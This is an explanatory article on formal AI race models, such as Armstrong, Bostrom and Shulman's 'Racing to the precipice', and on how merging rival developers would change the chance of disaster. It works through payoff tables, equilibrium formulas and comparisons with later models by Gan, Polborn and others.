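# What formal AI race models predict about merging rival developers into one project

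## What an AI race model is, and what merging changes in one

An AI race model is a small mathematical description of developers who each want to build a very powerful AI system first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Economists and philosophers use such models to calculate how careful each developer will be when it expects its rivals to face the same temptation. The best-known model comes from *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The report assumes that the first such AI would transform the world, and finds that adding developers or increasing the hostility between them can make a disaster more likely.

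The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Race models give some support to the idea of solving this problem by merging the competitors into one project. But "merging" can mean several things in a model, and some of them can make a race more dangerous.

### The parts of a race model

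The players are n teams, each an independent developer, whether a company, a laboratory or a state. Teams can differ in capability, which is how good a team is at building AI before it decides how much safety to give up. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the 2013 model, attributes capability to talent, money and other resources.

In the 2013 model, the fastest team always wins the prize. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, uses a model in which speed improves a team's odds but does not guarantee a win. In its worked example, three level labs would each win a third of the time, while a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time. Decisiveness is how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning.

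A race model also has to assume that going faster reduces safety. In some models developers gain speed by cutting corners on safety, while in others the danger is haste, which leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up. A result about corner-cutting need not hold for haste. Armstrong and colleagues model corner-cutting by giving each team a safety level s between 0 and 1, and a team that lowers its s gets faster. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, have firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Gan models haste by fixing each lab's safety research at 5 percent of its computing power and letting the lab choose only how much to spend on making its AI more capable. In Gan's baseline, a slower lab is safer because safety knowledge has had more months to build up before the most dangerous systems arrive. Fudenberg and Koh (2026),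 in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, likewise let two firms choose any speed from a full pause to full speed, while safety advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls.

In most of these models, a disaster harms everyone. Armstrong and colleagues give every team a payoff of 0 if the winner's AI goes wrong, and in Gan's model a catastrophe at any one lab destroys every lab's stake. A team that speeds up therefore endangers its rivals too, but it ignores their losses when deciding how fast to go. Gan calls these ignored losses the hazard externality. A few race games have no shared disaster. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of how language models play such games, an unsafe company advances 1.5 steps a round instead of 1, and the growing risk of a setback falls on that company alone. There is less for merging to correct in a game like that, because one company's speed doesn't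 endanger the others.

Solving a race model means finding its Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every team, which is easiest to see with two teams.

### Why two teams may both cut safety

Suppose teams A and B are equally capable and each chooses to be careful or hasty. A careful team's AI is perfectly safe. A hasty team's AI causes a disaster one time in five, but a hasty team always beats a careful one. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.

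In this example, each developer values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 0.4, and a disaster at 0. The difference between the first two values is the enmity e, here 0.6. It measures how much worse a rival's success is than one's own, from 0 (no worse) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The numbers are invented, but Armstrong and colleagues use the same scale. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar one, with a payoff of 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, where W is the size of the winner's advantage.

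Each cell gives A's average payoff first and B's second.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.32, 0.80 |
| **A is hasty** | 0.80, 0.32 | 0.56, 0.56 |

When both teams are careful, each has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.4, for an average of 0.70. If only A is hasty, it is certain to win and its AI has a four in five chance of being safe, so A averages 0.80 and B averages 0.32. When both are hasty, each averages four fifths of 0.70, or 0.56.

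In the table, haste raises A from 0.70 to 0.80 if B is careful, and from 0.32 to 0.56 if B is hasty. So A does better by being hasty whatever B does, and the same is true for B. They end up at 0.56 each with a one-in-five chance of disaster, although both would prefer 0.70 and no danger. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise between the teams changes little, because a team that believes its rival's promise can still get 0.80 by breaking its own.

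The result depends on the numbers. If hasty AI causes a disaster two times in five, a lone hasty team gets only 0.60, so each team does better by being careful as long as the other is careful. Yet mutual haste remains an equilibrium, because a team that turns careful while its rival stays hasty loses the race and makes nobody safer. The game now has a good equilibrium and a bad one, and which one the teams reach depends on what they expect of each other. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing is similarly persistent in their much richer model, where firms can change speed at any date. Greater danger and faster safety progress both favour slowing down. But with a linear hazard (the hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that none has happened yet), racing remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

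### Four things a merger can change

A merger turns two or more teams into one decision-maker with a shared payoff. A full merger leaves no rival, while a partial merger leaves at least one outsider, a team that stays out and can still race.

In the table, a full merger puts A and B under one owner, who adds up the two payoffs. The owner gets 1.40 if both teams are careful and 1.12 in every other cell, so the owner chooses care without any change in ethics or technology. This is the simplest case for merging, and it rests entirely on the shared payoff. A real merger would also change other things.

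Merging rival developers would reduce the number of teams in the race. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams can add danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry into more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources from safety toward speed, so merging firms should shift some of it back.

Teams can share payoffs to different degrees, and a model can represent more sharing as lower enmity (e). If e falls from 0.6 to 0.3 in the two-team example, each team gets 0.85 when both take care and would still get 0.80 by abandoning care alone, so neither gains by doing so. There are still two teams, and rivals that owned large stakes in each other might get this far without merging. Economists often use the fully shared payoff as a benchmark. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) compares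 rival firms with firms that maximise their joint profit, and finds that competition can bring AI to market too early even when joint profit would favour the right date. It also finds cases where rivals wait too long, each hoping to learn from the other's experiments.

Shared knowledge is harder to classify because it can mean knowing how far along a rival is or knowing how a rival's methods work. Armstrong and colleagues find, surprisingly, that the first kind increases the danger, which matters for teams that show each other their progress during merger talks and then fail to merge. For the second kind, Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and each lab's research advances the whole field together, so each lab bears all the danger that its own research adds. The labs slow to the pace they would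 have chosen jointly, without merging. Gan concedes that real releases are late and incomplete, which brings back some of the competition.

Finally, a merger pools talent and compute (the chips and data centres AI runs on), making the merged team more capable than either developer alone. The team may use its lead to take more care, or it may reach dangerous AI sooner. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources per firm always bring powerful AI closer, but whether they raise or lower the risk of doom depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value.

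These changes can have opposing effects. Suppose two of three rivals merge. There are fewer teams, and the two partners no longer care which of them wins. They also have twice the chips, so the outsider faces a stronger opponent and might either hurry or give up. No general argument settles the net effect, and most papers avoid the problem by changing one thing at a time. That is sensible modelling, but it makes the results hard to use as forecasts about mergers. When Gan goes from three labs to two, for example, each remaining lab keeps only its own compute, and the third lab's chips disappear. That resembles a lab closing more than two labs merging. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold the industry's total resources fixed, which is closer to what a merger does.

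### Arrangements that stop short of a merger

Public debate often confuses mergers with weaker forms of cooperation. The closest of these to a merger is a common rule, which sets one speed for all developers but leaves them separate. Gan's version fixes the share of compute that every lab may spend on capability research, at the level that maximises the labs' total payoff. In the two-team example, a common rule would forbid haste and leave each team with 0.70, but a team that cheated unnoticed could still get 0.80. The rule therefore has to be enforced, which a merger avoids by removing the incentive to cheat. A merged owner could also close all but one of the projects, which isn't an option under a rule that sets the same speed for every lab.

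The nearest 2026 example of a common rule is a proposed treaty that Finke (2026) examines in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The NATO states and China would accept one ceiling on the compute used to train an AI and raise it in steps. Development would continue under the ceiling, since better data and algorithms would still yield better systems. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's data centres, so signatories would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

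A joint standards body changes less than a merger does. In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. According to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The plan is modelled on the self-regulator of American brokerage firms, though nobody had yet specified the new body's enforcement powers. Such a body can set minimum precautions, but if it doesn't change the prize or the pace of development, the reward for finishing first stays the same.

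Voluntary safety commitments are looser still. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated September 29, 2026, calls for four layers of controls and audits. The chip maker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta) signed it. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race because it sets no penalties and does not mention speed, but that its audits could lower risk by raising safety effort. A voluntary pledge on speed would also fail, because each lab would gain by breaking it. In Gan's illustrative three-lab case, a race carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one lab slows to the jointly best pace and the other two respond in their own interest, the chance falls to 57 percent. A rule that bound all three would lower it to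 6 percent.

Labs can also adopt individual features of a merger without merging. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing, sharing information about incidents and safety methods, pooling compute for safety work, and agreed pauses. Felstead worries that antitrust law could discourage such collaboration, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can look like a cartel, and even the chance of a lawsuit may deter labs.

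### Proposals for a joint project

Proposals for a single project usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The policy researcher Miles Brundage has suggested a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which companies and countries would work together on one civilian project. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, he expects it to bring scattered safety and security experts together and to gain enough of a lead to take its time. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international satellite organisation. Its member countries would ban frontier training outside the project and fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than otherwise. Forethought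 accepts that this would speed up AI, in exchange for being able to stop and start. OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". In a race model, this is a merger that waits for a clear leader. The number of developers, n, falls by one, and the leader gains OpenAI's help. The company's newer principles drop the promise, as Euronews (2026) reported in April.

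## The "Racing to the Precipice" model step by step

In the two-team example, each team could only be careful or hasty. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team can choose any safety level between 0 and 1, and one team can be ahead by chance before any team reduces safety. The algebra is short, and most of it is a comparison of one small gain with one small loss.

### The set-up

Each of the n teams draws a capability x at random from the range between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely and no link between one team's draw and another's. Each team then picks its safety level s. Its score is

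score = x − s

and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. With probability s the winner's AI works as intended, and with probability 1 − s it causes a disaster. The payoffs are those of the two-team example: 1 for a team's own success, 1 − e for a rival's and 0 for a disaster.

A team that wins with safety s therefore has an expected payoff of s, and a team that loses to a rival with safety s has an expected payoff of (1 − e)s. When both teams are equally careful, winning is worth es more than losing, and this difference is the only incentive to cut corners in the model.

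The subtraction puts skill and precautions on one scale. A team that drops all its precautions, from s = 1 to s = 0, adds exactly one point to its score. If µ is 0.1, the most skilled team possible is a tenth of a point ahead of the least skilled, so a small cut in precautions can outweigh any difference in skill. If µ is 5, two teams differ in skill by about 1.7 points on average, which is more than the weaker team could make up by dropping all its precautions.

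A team takes some precautions because winning is worth nothing if its AI then destroys everything. It accepts a lower chance of winning in return for a lower chance of disaster if it wins. *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that if precautions had only drawbacks, no team would take them, even without competitors.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium under three assumptions about what the teams know. They suggest that real teams might reach it gradually, with each team repeatedly cutting its safety a little in response to the others' cuts. The numerical examples below use two teams with an enmity of 0.6, as before, and a capability range of 1.

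### When nobody knows any team's capability

In the no-information case, teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. "Racing to the Precipice" describes this as close to the state of AI research in 2013, because organisations had a clear idea of their resources and knowledge but not of how hard AI would be to build or which route would lead there.

With nothing to tell them apart, all teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its score goes up by ε and its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ, because a wider capability range spreads the teams out and leaves fewer of them within reach. Winning adds es, so the cut gains the team εes/µ on average. The cost arises in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/n. There its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the cost is ε/n. In equilibrium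 the gain and the cost are equal:

es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

Safety can't exceed 1, so every team takes full precautions once µ reaches en. The number of teams affects only the downside of cutting safety. A team's carelessness can cause a disaster only if that team wins, and in a crowded race any one team seldom wins.

In the worked example, s is 1/(0.6 × 2), or 0.83. If a team cut s by another 0.01, its chance of winning would rise from 50 to 51 percent. Winning is worth 0.5 more than losing (0.6 × 0.83), so the team would gain 0.005. It would also lose 0.01 in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, an expected loss of 0.005. The gain and loss cancel, so neither team has a reason to change s, and the chance of disaster is 17 percent.

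### When each team knows only its own capability

With private information, a team's safety can depend on its capability, so the equilibrium is a rule s(x) instead of a single number. "Racing to the Precipice" assumes that a more capable team ends up with a higher score, since otherwise it would do better to discard some of its capability. The most capable team therefore always wins. A team with capability x beats a given rival with probability x/µ, and all n − 1 rivals with probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹.

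A small cut in safety now lets the team overtake rivals slightly more capable than itself. How far up it reaches depends on how tightly the scores are bunched. If capable teams also take more precautions, they give back part of their advantage, and the scores lie closer together than the capabilities do. Write s′(x) for the rate at which safety rises with capability. A cut of ε then overtakes rivals who are up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) more capable. The chance that the strongest rival lies in that narrow band is the width of the band times (n − 1)xⁿ⁻²/µⁿ⁻¹, and each such overtaking gains the team es. On the other side, the team loses ε whenever it would have won anyway, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Setting gain equal to loss and cancelling the common factors leaves

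e(n − 1)s(x)/(1 − s′(x)) = x

A straight line through zero solves this. With s(x) = kx, the equation becomes ke(n − 1) = 1 − k, and so

s(x) = x/(e(n − 1) + 1)

again with a ceiling of 1. The line starts at zero because a team at the very bottom of the range almost never wins, so the precautions it gives up cost it almost nothing.

In the example, the rule is s = x/1.6. A team with a capability of 0.8 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and even the best possible team chooses only 0.63. Armstrong and colleagues calculate the overall danger by averaging 1 − s(x) over the capability of the winner, which is the highest of the n draws. The higher of two draws between 0 and 1 averages two thirds, so the winner's safety averages 0.42 and the chance of disaster is 58 percent.

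### When every team knows every capability

When information is public, the teams know who is ahead and by how much. The lead, ∆, is the leader's capability minus the second team's. The outcome depends on whether the second team would gain by choosing a lower safety level than the leader.

Suppose the leader chooses safety s. To win, the second team must make up its deficit of ∆ through extra carelessness, so its own safety has to be just below s − ∆. If it does this, it wins and averages about s − ∆. If it lets the leader win, it averages (1 − e)s. It has no reason to undercut as long as

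s − ∆ ≤ (1 − e)s, that is, s ≤ ∆/e

The leader chooses the highest safety level that satisfies this condition, which is ∆/e, or 1 if its lead is at least e. Teams in third place or lower don't affect the result, because they would have to give up even more safety to win.

Say the leader has a capability of 0.8 and the second team 0.5. The lead is 0.3, and the leader's safety is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. The second team could win only by cutting its safety below 0.2, which would earn it slightly less than 0.2. Losing earns it 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so it has no reason to make that cut. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with a level just under 0.3, and would prefer that to the 0.24 it would get by losing.

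That explains why a more careful leader would provoke an attack, but in equilibrium the leader must also gain nothing by being more careful while the second team's choice stays fixed. The second team's low safety ensures this. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives that safety level as (1 − e)∆/e, which is 0.2 in the example. Both teams then have a score of 0.3, so the calculation has to award ties to the leader. With any extra precaution, the leader would lose the race and its payoff would fall from 0.5 to 0.08 (0.4 × 0.2). A losing team can therefore make the outcome more dangerous just by staying close behind.

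The chance of disaster is the average of 1 − ∆/e over all possible leads. Among n teams, the average lead is µ/(n + 1). If µ is smaller than e, no lead is large enough for full safety, and the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)). For a larger µ, some leads exceed e, and the formula needs an extra term because safety cannot exceed 1. In the example, the chance of disaster is 48 percent.

### How the danger depends on the capability range

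These are the disaster probabilities for two or more teams with some enmity between them. In each case, the first formula applies when µ is below the stated limit, and the second applies when µ is at or above it.

| What teams know | Limit for µ | Chance of disaster below the limit | Chance of disaster from the limit on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | en | 1 − µ/(en) | 0 |
| Only their own | e(n − 1) + 1 | 1 − nµ/((n + 1)(e(n − 1) + 1)) | (e(n − 1) + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)µⁿ) |
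| Everyone's | e | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) | 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)µⁿ) |

For two teams with an enmity of 0.6, the formulas give:

| Capability range µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 92% | 96% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 58% | 79% | 72% |
| 1 | 17% | 58% | 48% |
| 2 | 0% | 21% | 27% |
| 5 | 0% | 3% | 12% |

In every column, the danger falls as µ, the range of capabilities, widens. A wide range usually leaves a large gap between the teams, so a small cut in safety adds danger but is unlikely to change who wins. Which of the three columns shows the most danger depends on µ and on the enmity.

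Near µ = 0, by contrast, the teams are practically identical, and whichever is slightly less careful is certain to win. They undercut each other's safety until none is left, much as two shops with identical goods undercut each other's prices until no profit is left. Disaster becomes nearly certain in all three cases. Even a little enmity is enough to start this, because a team can guarantee a win with a tiny cut in safety.

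Armstrong and colleagues think little can be done to change µ, which they believe depends mostly on the technology. Their best suggestion is to steer research towards approaches in which recklessness brings little advantage.

The race also leaves the teams themselves badly off. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives a team's average payoff as the chance of avoiding disaster multiplied by [1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n]. With two teams and an enmity of 0.6, the bracketed term is 0.70, which is what each team receives in the two-team example when both take care. When µ is 1 and everyone's capability is public, each team averages 0.36, about half as much.

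### Which assumptions matter for a merger

"Racing to the Precipice" (2013) lists "merging into joint projects" among the ways to lower enmity, along with building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. It also says that the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams is "to encourage groups to merge". A merger can therefore enter the formulas as lower enmity (e) or fewer teams (n), but the paper does not model the merger itself. When the paper appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016, Armstrong and colleagues added a sentence to the abstract that made its practical lessons conditional on the results holding up in more realistic models.

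Lowering n by one to represent a merger doesn't change the range from which teams draw their capabilities. The merged team is therefore no more capable on average than either partner was alone, even though it has pooled their talent and chips. The model has no rule for combining capabilities, so anyone who applies it to a real merger has to add one.

A bigger problem with the case for merging is that the model has no penalty for delay. A safe success is worth 1 whether it comes next year or in fifty years, so a sole developer, certain to win and with a payoff of s, chooses s = 1. (Putting n = 1 into the formulas gives the wrong answer, because they apply only when there is a rival to overtake.) A full merger therefore brings perfect safety in this model, but that result follows from assuming that rivals are the only reason to hurry and that any team can achieve perfect safety by going slowly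 enough. Gan drops the first assumption and separates the pressure to hurry into a preference for earlier rewards, the hazard externality and the contest for the prize. Only the last two come from having competitors.

The teams also decide only once, all at the same time. No team can respond when a rival cuts safety, wait for news or become more careful as dangerous AI gets close. The model also can't distinguish a merger agreed at the outset from one that follows years of racing. Racing can persist even when teams can respond to each other. In the model of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, which allows such responses, permanent racing by both firms is the only equilibrium if the danger is low enough, the firms care enough about early profits, and they start equally capable and no more capable than current safety allows.

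Another assumption is that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, however careless the losing projects were. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this by letting overall safety depend on both teams, as it would if each ran dangerous tests along the way. Each team then bears less of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it takes less care. If both teams count equally, safety in the worked example falls from 0.83 to 0.58 under their no-information formula, and the chance of disaster rises from 17 to 42 percent. A merger that closed one of the two projects would remove a source of danger that the 2013 model omits.

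The model also has the highest-scoring team win, however small its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since research involves luck. In their version, a team's chance of winning rises smoothly with its lead, at a rate set by the decisiveness m. With a lead of 0.1 points, a team wins 62 percent of the time if m is 5 and 73 percent if m is 10. As m grows without limit, their results approach those of Armstrong and colleagues. In the no-information and private-information cases, any danger rises with m, so the 2013 model describes the most dangerous version of the race. With public information the pattern is less regular, but an extremely decisive race is still more dangerous than one decided by luck. If real AI research is less predictable than the 2013 model assumes, there is less corner-cutting for a merger to prevent.

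Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and American spending on the bomb then rose steeply while caution declined. The example fits the theory, though the United States had also entered the war by then.

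Every pair of teams in the 2013 model has the same enmity, so it makes no difference which two merge. In practice, it should matter a good deal. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have accepted less risk in building the atomic bomb if its rival had been Britain instead of Germany. Friendly teams are probably the easiest to merge, and a merger between them could leave the most hostile pair still racing. Armstrong and colleagues mention unequal enmity as a possible refinement but don't pursue it.

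Finally, the score formula assumes that safety always slows a team down. Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubts that the trade-off is so simple. If customers reward careful companies, or if useful AI has to work closely with people over long periods, a developer may become safer and more competitive at the same time. Competition would then bring some of the safety gains that come from a merger in the model. Brundage thinks the model in its current form is probably too simple to fit reality, and values it mainly for exposing assumptions and prompting richer models.

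## What happens to safety as the number of teams falls

The simplest way to put a merger into the 2013 model is to lower n and change nothing else. Take an enmity of 0.5 and a capability range of 1, and let mergers shrink a field of five teams. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
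|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Danger falls in every column as the number of teams falls, but for different reasons. With no information, each team is more likely to win when it has fewer rivals, so its own carelessness is more likely to affect the outcome. Each team's safety level rises from 0.4 with five teams to 0.67 with three and 1 with two. With public information, the leader's safety depends on its lead, which tends to be larger when there are fewer teams. The average lead is a sixth of a point with five teams and a third of a point with two. At this level of enmity, a lead of half a point is enough for full safety.

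The private-information column falls the least because two effects partly offset each other. A team of given capability takes twice the precautions when it has one rival instead of four (s = x/1.5 instead of x/3). But the winner of a smaller field is less capable on average (0.67 with two teams, 0.83 with five), and under private information less capable teams take fewer precautions. The winner's average safety therefore rises only from 0.28 to 0.44.

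How much a merger helps also depends on the capability range, µ. If µ is 0.1, going from five teams to two lowers the chance of disaster from 96 to 90 percent with no information, from 97 to 96 percent with private information and from 97 to 93 percent with public information. Mergers that leave two teams help little here, where the danger is greatest, because the teams are so alike that a single rival is enough to start a nearly all-out race. When the capability range is wide, mergers may be unnecessary. With no information and a µ of 2, four teams already take full precautions, so reducing them to two changes nothing.

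### When more teams are safer

When each team knows only its own capability, having fewer teams can make the race more dangerous. A team of any given capability takes more care when it has fewer rivals, but the winner is likely to be less capable, and less capable teams take more risks. Armstrong and colleagues find that once µ, the importance of capability relative to risk-taking, is high enough, adding teams makes the race safer. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

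With two teams, each takes full precautions if its capability is at least 1.5, and each has a 30 percent chance of falling short. The more capable team always wins, so the winner takes less than full precautions only if both teams fall short, which happens 9 percent of the time. In those cases the winner's safety level averages two thirds, so a third of them end in disaster, for an overall risk of 3.0 percent.

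With five teams, the bar for full precautions rises to 3, and each team has a 60 percent chance of missing it. Any given team is therefore twice as likely to cut corners. But a careless winner now requires all five to miss the bar, which happens only 7.8 percent of the time, and the best of five such teams is usually close to it. Its safety averages five sixths, which leaves a 1.3 percent chance of disaster. In general, when µ is above the bar,

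chance of disaster = (bar/µ)ⁿ × 1/(n + 1), where bar = e(n − 1) + 1

A larger n raises the bar, but it also means that more teams have to miss it together.

Adding teams reduces the danger only up to a point. In this example the danger is lowest with four teams, at 1.25 percent. With ten teams it reaches 17 percent, because the bar has risen above the top of the capability range and every team cuts corners. Going from five teams to four would barely change the risk, while going from three to two would nearly double it, from 1.6 to 3.0 percent.

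The exception has limited importance because these risks are small. At an enmity of 0.5, five teams become safer than two only when µ exceeds about 3.8, where the chance of disaster has already fallen to 5 percent. Armstrong and colleagues think splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and the separated teams would somehow have to forget what they knew about each other's capabilities.

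### Which teams merge

The formulas average over every possible set of capabilities, but a real merger joins two particular teams. Under public information, the effect on safety depends heavily on which two teams merge. The calculations below apply the 2013 model to specific mergers and are not published results.

Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, and enmity is 1. The leader's safety then equals its lead, 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. The model has no rule for combining capabilities, so the table shows two cases. The merged team is either only as capable as its better partner or, because it pools talent and chips, 0.2 more capable.

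| Merger | Disaster risk if pooling adds nothing | Disaster risk if pooling adds 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 70% |
| First and second | 60% | 40% |
| First and third | 70% | 50% |
| Second and third | 70% | 90% |

Merging the top two teams removes the leader's closest pursuer, but merging the lower two can create a closer one. With a capability of 0.8, the new team trails by only 0.1, and the leader gives up most of its remaining precautions to stay ahead. If pooling added 0.3, the merged team would draw level and disaster would be certain. With a still larger gain, it would overtake the leader and the danger would start to fall again. Trailing teams have a motive to merge because catching up may be their only chance of winning.

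The same difference explains the average figures. With e at 0.5 and µ at 1, going from three teams to two under public information lowers the risk from 53 to 42 percent. If pooling adds nothing, 42 percent is also the average risk after merging two of the three teams at random, but the whole reduction comes from merging the top two. That merger lowers the risk to 19 percent on average, while either of the others leaves it at 53 percent.

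The number of teams is therefore a poor guide to whether a proposed merger would help. Two mergers can each reduce the field from three teams to two, and one can raise the danger while the other lowers it.

### Why two rivals can be the worst case

The economist Mattias Polborn reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In his model, two is the most dangerous number of competitors, and each additional one makes the race safer.

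Each team in this model decides how loosely to restrict its technology, for example how much an AI may do independently. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger but also bring it closer to an unknown threshold beyond which it destroys everyone. If no catastrophe happens, the teams compete for a prize, and stronger technology improves a team's odds by an amount that depends on the decisiveness, α. A catastrophe is worth −1 to each team, losing is worth 0, and winning is worth π.

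π measures how much danger a team would accept to win. In 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton learned that an atomic bomb might conceivably ignite the ocean, and his first reaction was that Nazi rule would be better than taking that chance. Polborn treats this reaction as a π of 0. With a π of 0.1, a team values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe.

All teams end up equally reckless in equilibrium, even if some care much more about winning than others. Only the loosest restrictions determine the danger, so a team that is stricter than its most reckless rival weakens its own technology and protects nobody. The team that values winning most therefore sets the level for everyone. If the danger rises in a straight line as restrictions loosen, the safest equilibrium has

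chance of catastrophe = 1/(1 + n(n + π)/((n − 1)απ))

as long as this is below the danger with no restrictions at all. With π at 0.1, the formula gives:

| Teams | Low decisiveness (α = 3) | High decisiveness (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

High decisiveness makes the teams very reckless even though the prize is worth only a tenth of the loss. These outcomes are also the best available. Another equilibrium always exists in which every team drops all restrictions, because no team can make the world safer by being careful alone.

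More teams reduce the danger in this model because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. When all teams are evenly matched, the gain from loosening restrictions slightly is proportional to (n − 1)/n², which is 0.25 for two teams, 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. The expected loss from loosening hardly changes, because a catastrophe destroys a team whether or not it would have won. Polborn proves that more teams reduce the danger when the prize is worth no more than the loss from a catastrophe. When the prize is worth twice that loss, the formula gives a higher risk for three teams than for two.

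In the 2013 model, by contrast, a team's carelessness does harm only if that team wins, and each team is less likely to win in a larger field. Gan's baseline is similar in that each lab accounts for a smaller share of the total danger as the number of labs grows. In that baseline, the chance of catastrophe rises from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five.

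So the effect of a merger depends partly on whether an extra developer brings a new way for things to go wrong. Polborn assumes a single threshold for everyone, so ten teams are no more dangerous than one if they all apply the same restrictions. This assumption fits the fear about the atomic bomb, because the physics was the same for every country. It fits AI less well if developers use different methods and make different mistakes. Each additional project would then add some danger of its own, which a merger could remove by closing that project.

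Polborn does not model mergers directly, but the importance of the team keenest to win suggests that which teams merge would matter here too. If two moderate teams merged, the keenest team would still set the level of danger, with one fewer rival to beat. A merger that absorbed the keenest team might help more, if the new owner cared less about winning.

### When firms divide a fixed pool of resources

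A year later, Polborn published a model with Bueno de Mesquita and another co-author in which more competitors make the race more dangerous. Safety and speed draw on the same fixed pool of resources in this model, whereas restrictions in his earlier model only reduced a team's strength in the contest. As more firms divide the pool, AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring what the paper calls doom, so mergers should make the race slower and safer.

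Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical number of firms above which the expected value to them of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms race even above that number. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

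An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose AGI leads to doom one time in five, whoever builds it. Every firm's payoff is −1 if doom occurs. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the others get 0. With three equal firms, each has an average payoff of 0.07 (a third of 0.8, minus 0.2). With five, the average is −0.04, so all would be better off if nobody built AGI. Yet a firm that quits while the other four continue averages −0.20, because it still faces doom but can no longer win. The critical number in this example is four, where the average payoff is zero. The example holds the chance of doom fixed, but in the paper's model extra firms also raise it.

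Whether extra resources for every firm raise or lower the risk of doom depends on the same critical number. According to UChicago Harris, they can improve safety when there are few firms, because developers can spend more on safety as well as capability.

Timing may explain the change of sign. A firm deciding whether to speed up compares winning now with letting the race take its course. If every firm has more resources, the race ends sooner, so its expected result counts for more in today's decision. When that result is good on average, the firm has less reason to hurry and can put more into safety. When it is bad, letting the race run becomes less attractive, so the firm has more reason to try to win first. Adding discounting to the example produces this pattern if the chance of doom depends on the share of resources firms spend on safety. The effect then changes sign where the average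 payoff is zero.

Giving an industry more computing power could increase the danger when there are many firms but reduce it after enough mergers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capability. A merger also raises the average resources of each firm, even if the total stays the same. The fixed-pool result already accounts for this, and fewer firms still means less risk.

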